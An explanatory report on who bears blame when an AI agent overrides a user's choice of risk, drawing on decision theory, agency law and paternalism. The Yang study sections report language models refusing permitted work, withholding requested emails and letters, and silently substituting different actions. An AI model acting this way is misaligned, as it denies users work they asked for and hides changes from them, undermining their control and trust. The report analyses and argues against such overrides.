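# Blame when an AI agent overrides a user's choice of risk

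## Overriding a user's choice of risk: the question and the terms

An AI agent is a software system that carries out tasks for a person with little supervision, such as booking travel, sending messages or placing investments. Most such tasks carry some risk, and people differ in how much risk they accept. An override happens when an agent carries out a different choice from the one its user asked for, without the user's agreement. This report covers only overrides meant for the user's own good, not those meant to protect other people or profit the developer, or those caused by a fault. A cautious override replaces the requested option with a less risky one, and a bold override replaces it with a riskier one.

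The question is how much blame the agent's side bears for an override once the outcome is known. One answer is that blame is asymmetric, so the agent is to blame for a bad outcome but a good outcome does not excuse the override. Anyone who gives this answer must explain why chance, which decides whether a risky option succeeds, should count against the agent after a loss but not in its favor after a gain.

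### The €10,000 case

Suppose a user has €10,000. The safe option pays €10,300 for certain. The bold option pays €14,000 or €8,000 with equal chances, an average of €11,000. Suppose also that everyone can see afterwards what the bold option paid, as with the price of a listed share. The baseline for gains and losses is what would have happened if the agent had done as asked.

| User asked for | Agent chose | Bold option pays | Baseline | User receives | Difference |
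|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Bold | €14,000 | €10,300 | €14,000 | +€3,700 |
| Safe | Bold | €8,000 | €10,300 | €8,000 | −€2,300 |
| Bold | Safe | €8,000 | €8,000 | €10,300 | +€2,300 |
| Bold | Safe | €14,000 | €14,000 | €10,300 | −€3,700 |

A bold override raises the user's expected payoff by €700, and a cautious override lowers it by the same amount. A cautious override must therefore be justified by some other reason, and the most obvious one is the chance of ending with only €8,000.

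The choice of baseline affects what counts as a loss. A user who ends up €3,700 below the baseline after a cautious override still has €300 more than she started with. A user who ends up €2,300 below it after a bold override has lost €2,000 of her original money. If losses were measured from the original €10,000, only the bold override could cause one. Measuring from the baseline puts missed gains and losses on the same scale, but doesn't settle whether they deserve the same blame.

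### Why both users can be reasonable

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, ranks options by their average utility, where utility is a number for how much a person values each result. If utility equals money, the bold option ranks higher for everybody, because its average payoff is €11,000 and the safe option's is €10,300. A preference for the safe option fits the theory only if each further euro is worth less to the user than the one before.

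The philosopher Buchak, in *Risk and Tradeoffs*, argues that this treats two kinds of caution as one. In her example, Alice and Bob would both rather have $50 for certain than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice turns down the toss because she needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but turns it down because of his risk attitude, meaning the weight he gives to the worse and the better possible results of a choice.

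To represent Bob, Buchak adds a risk function, r, to the usual probabilities and utilities. For an option with two possible results, and with utility equal to money:

value = worst result + r(p) × (best result − worst result)

Here p is the chance of the best result. The user is sure to get at least the worst result, and r(p) is the weight given to the possible gain above it. The function runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never falls as p rises. If r(p) = p, the formula gives the ordinary average. If r(p) = p², a chance of one half gets a weight of one quarter.

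In the €10,000 case, the safe option is worth €10,300 to every user because it has only one possible result. A user with r(p) = p values the bold option at 8,000 + 0.5 × 6,000 = €11,000 and should ask for it. A user with r(p) = p² values it at 8,000 + 0.25 × 6,000 = €9,500 and should ask for the safe option. The preference flips where 8,000 + r(0.5) × 6,000 = 10,300, at r(0.5) ≈ 0.383. A fairly cautious user can still prefer the bold option. With r(p) = p^1.2, for example, r(0.5) is about 0.435 and the bold option is worth roughly €10,600. A request for the bold option is therefore poor evidence that the user is reckless.

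Buchak holds that people can rationally have different risk functions, just as they can rationally want different things. On her theory, both users are reasonable. A defender of expected utility would reply that r(p) = p is the only correct function, and that a user who values every euro equally but still asks for the safe option is making a mistake. The dispute matters most for bold overrides, because whether the agent has corrected an error or replaced one sensible strategy with another depends on which view is right.

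People differ in their attitudes to risk. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024), a study funded by OpenAI, cites lottery experiments by Holt and Laury. Depending on the condition, 56 to 81 per cent of participants were risk-averse, 13 to 29 per cent risk-neutral and 6 to 15 per cent risk-loving. An agent with one fixed attitude to risk would fail to match many of its users.

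### Whose attitude should govern

When one person chooses for another, the choice depends on somebody's risk attitude as well as on values and probabilities. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another*, Thoma (2022) distinguishes three views. On the permissive view, the chooser may apply any rational risk attitude, including her own. On the required view, she must apply one particular attitude, whatever she or the other person prefers. On the deferential view, she must adopt the other person's attitude, or her best guess at it.

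Suppose a user hands over the €10,000 with no instructions. On the permissive view, the agent may pick either option. The required view gives no answer until someone specifies which attitude to risk is binding. Risk neutrality would put every user into the bold option, and a sufficiently cautious standard would put every user into the safe one. On the deferential view, the agent should find out whether this user's r(0.5) is above or below 0.383.

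Philosophers disagree about how much risk to take when choosing for someone else. Thoma reports that Buchak finds it intuitive that we must defer to the person's risk attitude if we know it, and would have us apply the most risk-averse reasonable attitude if we don't. Buchak (2026) has since linked the problem, in a conference talk, to that of distributing benefits and burdens across people. Luc Bovens thinks it perfectly reasonable to choose more conservatively for others than they would for themselves, even if they are rational and well informed, because the chooser may refuse to let a terrible outcome happen on her watch. That would favour cautious overrides over bold ones. Thoma replies that if the risk attitude is the chooser's prerogative, it is unclear why she may depart from the other person's wishes only towards caution.

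All three views address how to choose for someone, but in an override the user has already chosen. Thoma suggests that a proxy, someone who makes a choice the other person would ordinarily make, may well be under stronger requirements to defer, and that a proxy who accepts concrete instructions appears to take on an obligation to follow them. So even the permissive view, which allows an agent latitude over an open task, does not by itself justify the same latitude against an explicit request.

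An example from Clatterbuck and colleagues helps distinguish refusing to help from overriding a choice. A financial adviser has no duty to help a client put all his savings into cryptocurrency, but he cannot stop the client from doing it. Declining leaves the choice with the client, but the adviser would override it if he agreed to help and then bought government bonds instead.

### Risk attitudes as means or as ends

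Thoma thinks that the case for deference depends on what a risk attitude is. It may be a means, a strategy for getting the things one values. Buchak sees it this way, and her risk function describes how a person structures the pursuit of her aims and is neither a belief nor a desire. A risk attitude may instead express an end, in which case the person cares about the chances themselves. The decision theorists Stefánsson and Bradley take this view and treat risk attitudes as desires about chances.

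Clatterbuck and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lucky adviser. You are risk-averse, and you learn that your adviser staked your retirement savings on an extremely risky bet, which paid off and left you slightly richer than a safe investment would have. If your risk aversion was only a means to money, you have lost nothing you value, but if you also value not having such risks taken with your savings, you have lost something despite the winnings.

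The same holds for a bold override that ends at €14,000. On the first reading, the user is €3,700 better off by her own standards. On the second, she has gained that money but lost the certainty she asked for, which she valued separately. Similarly, a cautious override takes away the chance of €14,000 from a user who wanted that chance for its own sake, even when the bold option would have paid €8,000. On the second reading, as Clatterbuck and colleagues put it, an agent harms its user whenever it acts on a risk attitude she does not endorse, whatever the result.

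The first reading does not necessarily clear the agent, because, as Clatterbuck and colleagues point out, a person can be wronged without losing anything of value. Respect for a person's judgement might extend to her choice of means, though Thoma doubts that it always does. A shopper who habitually takes the left of two identical lettuces has no complaint if a friend takes the right one. A risk attitude may matter more than that habit, perhaps as part of who someone is, but a cautious person may still be content for others to take more risk on her behalf. People may also hold risk attitudes of both kinds at once, and Thoma warns that the two will be hard to tell apart in practice. A verdict on an override that depends entirely on this distinction will therefore be hard to apply to a real user.

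### Proxies and tools

What the agent owes the user also depends on whether it is her proxy or a tool she uses. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe both models. A proxy agent represents its user, and its developers calibrate it to her risk attitude. An off-the-shelf tool is a means to good results, and its developers fix or tightly limit its risk profile. The user picks from a menu, as a saver picks between a conservative portfolio with 30 per cent in stocks and an aggressive one with 80 per cent. The proxy model fits the deferential view and treating risk attitudes as ends, while the tool model fits the permissive or required view and treating them as means. Clatterbuck and colleagues lean towards tools, partly because methods for measuring an individual's risk attitude are unreliable and partly because some users would choose reckless agents.

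Overrides are hard to defend under either model. A proxy misrepresents the user when it replaces her chosen option with another. With a tool, the user controls risk by choosing between known risk profiles, and she loses that control when a tool sold as conservative makes a bold bet. The tool model does allow limits that users know about beforehand, because an agent that never offers the bold option, and says so, does not override anyone's choice.

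The agent may also act for someone other than the user. In *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, Thoma (2022) asks whether such systems are proxies for individual users or for the designers and regulators who decide how many of them behave at once. The answer affects how the agent should treat risk. In her example, a rescue centre can either save one person for certain or take a 50 per cent chance of saving three. Choosing the certain rescue once is neither irrational nor immoral. But over a hundred independent cases, always taking the gamble saves 150 people on average, and the chance that it saves fewer than the 100 saved by the safe policy is below 0.5 per cent.

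The arithmetic is similar for money. If a developer put a hundred users into bold options with independent results, their combined total would fall below that of a hundred safe options only if 38 or fewer users got the better result, a chance of about 1 per cent. A policy of bold overrides could therefore look excellent to the developer. But around half of those users would end up €2,300 down, and the other users' gains would not go to them. The calculation also fails if all hundred accounts depend on the same share, since they then rise or fall together.

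Thoma regards choosing between the two standpoints as a hard problem, but she observes that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic (an interference with them, without their consent, for their own benefit) only if the choice was theirs to make. What to do with her own €10,000 was plainly the user's choice to make.

### Causing, blame and liability

"Responsible" can mean several things, and much of the disagreement over overrides comes from switching between these meanings. Clatterbuck and colleagues use a four-step scale from the philosopher David Shoemaker. A driver who has a seizure and crashes into a bank, giving a thief the chance to rob it, has only helped to cause the robbery. A child who helps the robber, thinking it is a game, acts intentionally, so the act is attributable to the child. A child who knows the point is to get money but doesn't understand what is wrong with stealing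 is answerable. An adult who does understand what is wrong with it is accountable.

Blame, the judgement that someone did wrong without adequate excuse, belongs at the top of this scale. An AI agent certainly causes the results of its overrides, but in 2024 Clatterbuck and colleagues doubted that the systems then expected would reach even the middle steps. They looked for accountability in the people who design, supervise and use them. Blaming "the agent" is therefore often shorthand for blaming the overriding side, meaning the agent together with the people and firms that built it, supplied it and set its rules. The user is not part of that side, though she may still bear some responsibility.

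Liability is the duty to compensate for a loss, and it can exist without blame. For example, Google promised to take on the legal risks if anyone challenged users of its Duet AI tool on copyright grounds. A firm can owe money under such a promise without having wronged the user. Someone can also be to blame without being liable. If a bold override was wrong, the user may still have been wronged even if it earned them €14,000 and left no financial loss to compensate for.

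Part of the supposed asymmetry arises because a bad result can create liability and a good result cannot, whatever anyone thinks about blame. Whether blame is asymmetric in the same way is disputed.

### What full ownership claims

Full ownership is the claim that the overriding side is fully responsible for a bad outcome, that the user shares none of the blame, and that bad luck is no excuse. Each of these three claims needs its own defence.

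The first concerns the size of the loss. After a bold override that ends at €8,000, the overriding side is responsible for the full €2,300. One could object that the agent exposed the user to a gamble with a higher average than the option she asked for, and that it should be responsible for the exposure but not for how the gamble turned out. After a cautious override, the whole loss is €3,700 that the user never held.

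The claim that the user bears no responsibility is separate and does not follow from the first, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people must divide. Two robbers, for example, can each be fully responsible for a robbery. A user who gave an agent sweeping permissions, or who watched the order go through and said nothing, might bear some responsibility even if the agent's side is responsible for every euro. In favour of the claim, Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that a user may not be responsible when an agent takes far more or less risk than she can identify with. Thoma finds it unfair to hold users responsible for choices whose design they did not control and that make sense only from the designer's standpoint.

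The remaining claim is that the overriding side cannot use bad luck as an excuse, even though the bold option was as likely to pay €14,000 as €8,000. This raises the problem of moral luck, which is that blame and praise seem to depend on results a person did not control. If two agents make the same bold override on the same evidence, one user may end up with €14,000 and the other with €8,000. It is fairly easy to accept that only the second user's loss calls for compensation, but much harder to say what the second agent's side did worse.

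## First, establish what the user asked for and what the agent changed

We need to know whether the agent overrode the user's choice before we can decide what luck adds to blame. An agent that thinks a request is unwise can respond in several ways without overriding it. Some actions that look like overrides are misunderstandings, or choices the user left to the agent.

### Seven responses to a request

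Suppose the user in the €10,000 case asks for the bold option, a share, and the agent thinks this is a mistake. The table ranks the agent's possible responses by how much choice they leave her, from most to least.

| Response | What the agent does | What the user can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Buys the share | Keep it or sell it |
| Warn | Explains the risk and buys the share | The same, with more information |
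| Ask again | Waits for her to confirm | Get the share with one more message |
| Delay | Holds the order for a time | Get the share later, if it is still on offer |
| Refuse | Declines and tells her | Buy the share some other way |
| Substitute openly | Buys the safe option and tells her | Try to reverse the purchase |
| Substitute silently | Buys the safe option and doesn't tell her | Nothing, until she finds out |

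The order can change with the circumstances. If the share price changes hourly, an agent that refuses promptly may leave the user more choice than one that delays for a day.

Only the two substitutions are overrides. A refusal leaves the €10,000 in the user's account, but after an open substitution she has to sell the safe option, perhaps at a cost, before she can buy the share, and its price may have risen in the meantime.

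Agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others, makes a similar distinction. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between persons, so its rules fit an AI system only by analogy. An agent must follow all lawful instructions from the principal, the person it acts for. It may also give up its authority, which takes effect once the principal has notice. An agent who disagrees can therefore tell the principal and stop acting, but can't do something else instead. An agent that silently does nothing hasn't given up its authority in this sense, because the user still thinks her order went through.

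A substitution is worse when the agent doesn't tell the user about it, because she can't undo a change she doesn't know about. She may also make other decisions believing the agent did what she asked, such as keeping the rest of her savings in cash because she thinks the money the agent handles is already at risk.

Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, compared open and silent interventions in an experiment with 360 people. Each managed a fictional $10,000 investment in a startup and wrote a letter supporting it with an AI assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted. When a leading investor pulled out, all the participants chose to withdraw and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter. Among those whose assistant complied, 88.3 per cent sent the cancellation. Among those whose assistant instead wrote a letter that kept the investment pending, without pointing out the change,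 75 per cent sent that letter and only 11.7 per cent sent a cancellation. This second group hardly felt challenged, rating the assistant as questioning their decision at 2.57 on a seven-point scale, against 2.52 in the group whose assistant complied. They could see the whole letter and ask for changes, so a user whose agent places an order out of sight has even less chance of noticing.

When the assistant openly argued against withdrawing, or asked permission to give its view, fewer participants sent a letter (between 46.8 and 60.7 per cent), but every letter they sent was a cancellation. Part of the drop may have occurred because these participants had to send another message before they got a draft. Still, asking again can make a user less likely to act, and the ranking in the table reflects only what she can do, not how likely she is to do it.

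Language models also substitute a different action for the requested one without being scripted to do so. Yang had six models help a simulated founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to keep it private and asked for an email to the board. In 90 runs, the models wrote the email as asked 9 times, withheld it 45 times, and wrote an email that only paused or delayed the listing 36 times. GPT-5.4 substituted in 13 of its 15 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 withheld the email in all 15. Checking only whether an email appeared would have missed the substitutions.

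### Override, misreading or discretion

An agent that misreads a request tries to do what the user asked but gets it wrong. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) gives the example of a traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent buys a non-refundable ticket with an extremely long layover, which she would have wanted to avoid but had not ruled out. The agent may have been careless, but it did not replace her choice with its own.

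An agent can also use discretion the user gave it. Under the rule quoted in Open Casebook's *Agency Law*, an agent may do what the principal's words state or imply, as the agent reasonably understands those words and the principal's aims. A reading is reasonable if it reflects a meaning the agent knows the principal gives to the words. If the agent knows of no such meaning, the American Law Institute's general test still requires it to reasonably believe, based on what the principal has communicated, that she wants it to act this way. Believing that the action would be good for her is not enough.

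Cases are harder when an instruction conflicts with the user's settled attitude. Yang collected public reports of such conflicts. One programmer, who wanted to learn, told an assistant at the start of a project not to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted. Another user asked for one more image prompt and called it a final attempt. The assistant refused because it took the day's repeated "final" attempts for procrastination. Only the programmer had authorised the assistant to enforce an earlier rule. Without such a rule, an instruction that goes against a user's habits may just mean that she has changed her mind.

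To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs the user's exact words, any earlier rules or permissions, and a record of how the agent understood the request, made before it acted. An agent that explains itself only after a complaint can describe almost any override as a misreading.

An investigator can also give the agent the same instruction without the earlier conversation. Yang did this in another scenario, in which a simulated executive decided to rehire a dismissed employee, or ruled it out, after ten rounds of discussion that had pointed the other way. With that history, six models withheld the requested letter in 73 of 270 runs. Without it, the five models that Yang could still test wrote all 130 letters, so misreading the request is a poor explanation for the refusals. When the executive later asked for the models' opinions, 268 of 270 responses took a position based on the conversation,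 including all 45 from GPT-5.5, which had never withheld a letter. An agent can have a view about what its user should do and still follow her instructions.

### "Grow this, but be sensible"

Suppose a user hands over the €10,000 and says, "Grow this, but be sensible." "Grow" rules out leaving the money idle, but either option could grow it, and the safe one is guaranteed to add €300. "Sensible" sets a limit on risk without giving a figure.

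The next step is to check whether the agent already knows what the user means by "sensible". If she said last month that it means never losing any of her capital, the share is ruled out because it may end up worth €8,000. An agent that remembers this and buys the share anyway makes a bold override. If she has called similar shares sensible before, the share is allowed.

If the agent knows of no such meaning, both readings are defensible, and the agent is using its discretion when it chooses either option in good faith. It may have used that discretion badly, especially if it could have asked her in one message. But it hasn't replaced her choice, because she hadn't made one.

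Whether the agent overrides the user also depends on what it thinks she wants. Buying the safe option is an interpretation of her request if the agent thinks she wants little risk, but an override if it thinks she wants the share and decides the share is bad for her. If the agent asks which option she means and she answers "the share", buying the safe option is a cautious override, however vague her first message was.

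### How well risk preferences can be known

Someone defending the agent might admit that it departed from the request but claim that it knew what the user really wanted. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish between stated preferences, which a person reports, revealed preferences, which best explain her behaviour, and deep preferences, which would best satisfy her deepest values. "Really wanted" often refers to deep preferences, which Clatterbuck and colleagues set aside because they are the hardest to elicit. That leaves the agent to work from what the user says and does.

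Poor memory and a wish to look good distort what people say about particular past decisions. General questions work better. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a survey of about 22,000 Germans by Dohmen and colleagues, in which asking people how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their overall inclination. Hypothetical lotteries work worse, because people underestimate how much they will avoid risk when real money is at stake. Different methods also rank the same people's caution differently. Records of real behaviour are more valid, but they may omit the options a user turned down and her reasons.

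Clatterbuck and colleagues therefore suggest asking users to rate their willingness to take risks from 0 to 10, then sorting the users into five broad classes. The agent would get a traveller who answers 0 or 1 to the airport six hours before an international flight, and a traveller who answers 9 or 10 there one hour before. Classes this broad may not show which option a user would prefer in the €10,000 case.

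Later evidence gives less reason for confidence. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, pooled 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. They estimated reliability, the share of differences between people that is not random error, at 0.61 for self-reported attitudes and 0.25 for behavioural tasks such as lotteries. The average correlation between two measures was 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement. It was about 0.1 or lower between different kinds of measure, such as a self-report and a lottery. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites 0.5 as the minimum for measures meant to capture the same thing.

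Combining many measures can make a risk score more reliable. *Structural projections to the nucleus accumbens link to impulsive components* used a general risk score built from 39 measures, with a reliability of 0.85 over six months. But few users would sit through 39 measures, and a stable score may still predict behaviour poorly. Asp, Abed and Millroth (2026), in *General risk preference comes up short when predicting risk-taking frequency*, surveyed 760 people about risks they took in daily life. General risk preference was no longer a useful predictor once the model included traits such as impulsivity and sensation seeking. Of six preferences for particular kinds of risk, only those for health and social risks, not financial risk, helped predict how often people took risks. The study combined many behaviours into one score, so it provides little evidence about any single investment, but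 it is evidence against inferring an investment choice from a general attitude to risk.

### Stated preferences against past choices

Ellis and Huang tested how well an AI agent can act on a person's risk preferences. Their 267 American subjects chose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then wrote instructions for an agent that would choose for them. The subjects then made their own choices in 13 new but similar pairs, without knowing that these choices would be used to score the agents. Both the subjects' and the agents' choices could determine a cash bonus, so subjects had a reason to choose carefully and write clearly. The main agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5.

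| Basis for the prediction | Share of new choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| No information about the subject | 65% |
| The subject's written instructions | 71% |
| Instructions an AI wrote from the subject's past choices | 73% |
| The subject's 13 past choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to those 13 choices | 75% |

Subjects' past choices were a better guide for the agent than their written instructions, and two well-chosen past choices were as good a guide as the instructions. AI-written instructions did about as well as the past choices, which suggests that subjects had trouble putting their preferences into words. But knowing a subject's 13 choices made the agent's predictions only nine percentage points more accurate than its predictions for a stranger. The agent was right 99 per cent of the time on easy pairs and 69 per cent on hard ones, where people are more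 likely to disagree. Some of the remaining errors may reflect subjects' own inconsistency.

Subjects whose choices more often violated expected utility theory were harder to predict, especially from their written instructions. An agent may therefore be especially likely to misjudge people with the kind of risk attitude Buchak describes. Subjects also could not reliably tell which agent predicted their choices more accurately. Excluding ties, 56 per cent picked the right one, which was not significantly better than chance.

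Results with GPT-5.4 were similar, except when a user's written instructions conflicted with her past choices. Instructions and past choices led to different predictions in about a quarter of cases. When the models were given both, Claude's predictions matched the instructions in 67 per cent of these conflicts and GPT-5.4's in 49 per cent. How much weight a user's stated wishes get relative to her past choices may therefore depend on which model she uses.

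### "I knew what you really wanted"

Even the 74 per cent figure overstates the case for an override, because no subject told the agent which lottery to pick. The experiment shows how well an agent can choose for someone who has left the choice open. A user who asks for a particular option has already given the best evidence of what she wants.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that an agent's predictions are right 74 per cent of the time and that a user's requests match what she wants 95 per cent of the time, a figure chosen only for illustration. Suppose also that she is equally likely to want either option and that the two kinds of error are independent. When the prediction contradicts the request, the chance that the prediction is right is:

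(0.74 × 0.05) / (0.74 × 0.05 + 0.26 × 0.95) ≈ 0.13

An agent that overrode her whenever it disagreed with her would be wrong about seven times in eight. It would be right more than half the time only if more than 26 per cent of her requests didn't match what she wanted.

The user's later agreement is also weak support. Of the 45 people who sent Yang's substituted letter, 34 later said they wanted to suspend the investment, and 11 still wanted to cancel. But 43.3 per cent of those whose assistant had complied also later preferred suspension. Yang asked only after the letters had gone out, so the substitution may have changed some people's minds.

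An agent's claim that "I knew what you really wanted" is therefore most believable when the user left the choice open and the agent had seen her make similar choices with real money. If her request was clear, the agent needs specific evidence that it was a slip, such as an extra zero or the name of the wrong company. An agent that notices such a slip can usually ask her about it.

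## Judge the override before looking at the result

Suppose an agent has just bought the safe option for a user who asked for the share, and the share price hasn't moved yet. Whatever made the purchase right or wrong has already happened. A judge will learn something about the share from its price a month later, but the agent didn't have that price when it acted. Clatterbuck and colleagues allow for this by offering two definitions of harm, which are causing someone a loss and exposing her to an unreasonable probability of one. A judge can assess harm of the second kind without waiting for the result.

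The judge can therefore consider the odds as the agent could have worked them out, what the user said, any sign that she was confused, how much time the agent had to reach her, and what else it could have done. Her later approval doesn't count at this stage because she gives it knowing the outcome.

The user's autonomy, her standing to run her own life, is a reason not to override her choice, but a protective duty can be a reason to do so. This duty to guard her against harm arises from care, role or special knowledge.

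### Paternalism, soft and hard

In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin gives three conditions for a paternalistic act. The act interferes with a person's liberty or autonomy, she has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

An override lacks the user's consent by definition, even if she never finds out about it, because on Dworkin's account a person can fail to consent without refusing. The words "only reason" matter when motives are mixed. If the agent's supplier earns a commission on the safe option, the purchase may be partly self-interested, and the user's own good can't be the whole defence.

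It is less obvious that the override limits her liberty, since she can still sell the safe option and buy the share. The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* avoids this difficulty because it also counts interference with a person's decision-making, which an override plainly involves.

Soft and hard paternalists disagree about which choices others may interfere with. In an example from John Stuart Mill, a man is about to cross a damaged bridge, and the people nearby can't warn him because he doesn't speak their language. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would let him cross if he does. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes permissible to stop him even if he knows. Joel Feinberg, who used the term "soft paternalism", thought that when a person is not acting fully voluntarily, others may give her information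 or point out faults in her reasoning. If she then makes a voluntary choice, they must respect it.

A soft paternalist agent could check that the user knows the share may end up worth €8,000, but it would have to buy the share once she confirmed. Only a hard paternalist could defend buying the safe option for a user who understands the risk and still wants the share.

Dworkin also distinguishes weak from strong paternalism. A weak paternalist interferes only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, while a strong paternalist will also interfere with ends that seem mistaken. Suppose the user needs the full €10,000 for a house deposit next month. The share has an even chance of leaving her short, so a weak paternalist has some reason to step in. If she has no such plan and gives more weight to the possible gain, a weak paternalist has little reason to object, even if we treat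 her risk attitude as only a means.

None of these labels settles a case by itself. *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws* quotes Feinberg's point that a principle for limiting liberty gives a reason that always has some weight but may not be decisive. Evidence that the user was misinformed is a reason to interfere, but the agent still has to show that it outweighs the reasons against interfering. Dworkin reports Mill's view that when the person is an adult of sound mind, the burden of proof falls on whoever interferes.

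### The choice was hers to make

One objection is that an override wrongs the user simply because the decision was hers. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, describes an argument that paternalism violates a right of autonomy whether or not its consequences are bad. Kantians reach a similar conclusion from the duty to respect other people's rational agency. They hold that denying an adult her own decision, even a mistaken one, treats her as a means to her own good.

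In the €10,000 case, the user can make this complaint as soon as the agent places the wrong order, without having to show a loss. The complaint is the same whether the agent moved her from the share to the safe option or the other way round.

But a right with no exceptions would forbid too much. *Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) adapts a case from the philosopher Goldman in which two friends are talking on a subway platform. One of them wants the uptown train but is so absorbed in the conversation that he jumps onto the downtown one. His friend drags him off, and he is annoyed until he learns why. Few people would accuse the friend of violating his rights. A defender of the right can agree, because the man never decided to go downtown and his friend helped him go uptown as he had intended. The objection therefore protects choices that people make knowing what they are choosing.

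Someone who rejects the right altogether might treat autonomy as one good among others and ask whether the override does more good than harm. That question has an answer in the €10,000 case. Switching a user with r(p) = p to the safe option costs her €700 by her own reckoning, since she values the share at €11,000. A user with r(p) = p², who values it at €9,500, gains €800. If the agent can't tell which of the two it is dealing with, the switch pays on average only if the chance that she is the second user exceeds:

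700 / (700 + 800) ≈ 0.47

In the earlier calculation, an agent that disagreed with a clear request was right only about 13 per cent of the time. At that rate, overriding her would cost her about €500 on average. In this case the override is unjustified even if only consequences matter.

### A low opinion of the user

Suber (1999) observes in *Paternalism* that paternalists assume they can make wiser decisions than the people they act for. A user may find that assumption insulting even when the agent is polite.

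How insulting the override is depends on what the agent assumes about the user. If it thinks she doesn't know that the share could fall to €8,000, the insult is mild, because anyone can miss a fact. It is worse if the agent thinks she has the facts but can't work out what an even chance means. It is worst if the agent accepts that she understands the bet but decides that she cares too much about the gain, because the agent then ranks its own attitude to risk above hers on a matter where reasonable people differ.

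Perhaps an AI system can't hold an insulting opinion of anyone, but the people who set its rules can. A firm expresses a view of particular customers if its agent overrides only those the firm has scored as poor decision-makers, but not if the agent never buys single shares for anyone. The blanket rule is less insulting but restricts more people, so avoiding insult can't be the only aim.

The objection also doesn't depend on hurt feelings. Yang's participants hardly felt questioned when the assistant silently changed their letter, and if only feelings mattered, hiding an override would solve the problem. Hiding it arguably makes the agent's judgement of the user worse, because the agent then also treats the user as someone who can't handle the truth.

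The low opinion of the user's judgment is sometimes correct, as when she has lost money on ten similar shares and asks for an eleventh. But knowing better doesn't by itself give anyone the authority to decide. A waiter who knows more about wine than the diner can recommend a different bottle, but he can't open it without asking. So this objection needs support from the claim that the choice was hers. It also gives a reason to prefer an open warning, which treats her as someone who can weigh the information.

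### A result that is not her doing

An override also leaves the user with a result she did not choose to bring about. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that acting on one's own risk attitude may be part of how a person sees herself, so that departing from it is alienating even if the result is good. In their example, a user whose email assistant arranges a dinner well will probably feel that he deserves some of the credit, but if it sends insults that are completely out of character for him, he disowns the message and is right to do so.

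A user can make this complaint before the result is known, because it applies whatever the result is. If she asked for the safe option and the agent bought the share, she gets the winnings or losses from a bet that someone else made with her money. Mill thought a person's way of arranging his life was best "because it is his own mode", whether or not it was best in itself. Some philosophers go further and doubt that infringing someone's autonomy can make her better off.

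How much this matters depends on what the choice means to the user. London and Heidari give the example of fishing, which is a central part of a good life for one person and one of several ways to spend time in nature for another. Similarly, an investor who only wants her savings to grow won't feel much estranged from a gain that came by another route, but one who has studied the company for months and wants to back her own judgement loses the chance to do so. The objection is modest in the €10,000 case as it stands, and would be much stronger for a founder deciding whether to take her company public.

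One defense of an override is that the user would have agreed if the agent had asked. This works on the subway platform, where the man still ends up going where he had chosen to go. It works less well when the user has made a real choice and the agent overrides it because it imagines she would have agreed to a different one. Her hypothetical agreement can help justify a different way of carrying out her plan, but it can't make the agent's plan her own.

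### The duty of care

The protective side can reasonably start from negligence law. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite *Donoghue v Stevenson*, the foundation of modern negligence claims, which requires people to take reasonable care to avoid acts or omissions that they can foresee would be likely to injure those closely affected. Someone who knowingly drives with bad brakes is reckless, while someone who never has the brakes checked is negligent. By the same reasoning, developers should test how their agents handle risk before releasing them.

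To support an override, this duty would have to protect the user from her own request, not only from the agent. Clatterbuck and colleagues think it may sometimes do so, by preventing people from making decisions "outside the boundaries of what is reasonable", though they acknowledge that this is controversial. They imagine an extremely risk-seeking financial assistant that puts a client's money into Powerball tickets or fashionable crypto coins. The client would very probably lose everything, with a minuscule chance of winning billions. They ask whether it would be responsible to offer such an assistant at all. They don't draw a general line between bold and unreasonable choices, because they expect it to depend on the stakes and the kind of decision.

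Even if a developer could draw that line, it would justify only a limit on what the agent will do. Clatterbuck and colleagues list a design called "deference with guardrails", in which the agent follows the user's risk attitude unless that attitude is unreasonable. Such an agent can refuse an order beyond the limit, but the duty of care gives it no reason to buy something else as well.

Buying something else can even breach the duty, because the agent then exposes the user to a risk the agent chose. With a bold override, the duty of care counts against the agent because it has risked money the user wanted to keep safe.

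### The duty of loyalty

Fiduciary law imposes a more demanding duty, requiring people such as lawyers, doctors and investment advisers to act in their clients' best interests. Conversational agents are not currently held to this standard. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues that they should be, because firms design them to seem like attentive advisers and give them access to very private information. He accepts that an ordinary tool has no duty of loyalty, but says a system that guides people across many areas of life is not an ordinary tool. In practice, the duty could fall on the companies that design and deploy the system.

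A fiduciary agent wouldn't grant every request. Erickson says it should refuse to give advice on self-harm, and it might suggest a helpline to a user with clear signs of a gambling problem. It would also have to disclose conflicts of interest, such as funding from payday lenders when a user asks about business loans. He admits that the duty could clash with the user's autonomy. He would decide which harms an agent should prevent by considering how severe and likely they are, whether they are acute or chronic, and whether they affect only the user or other people too.

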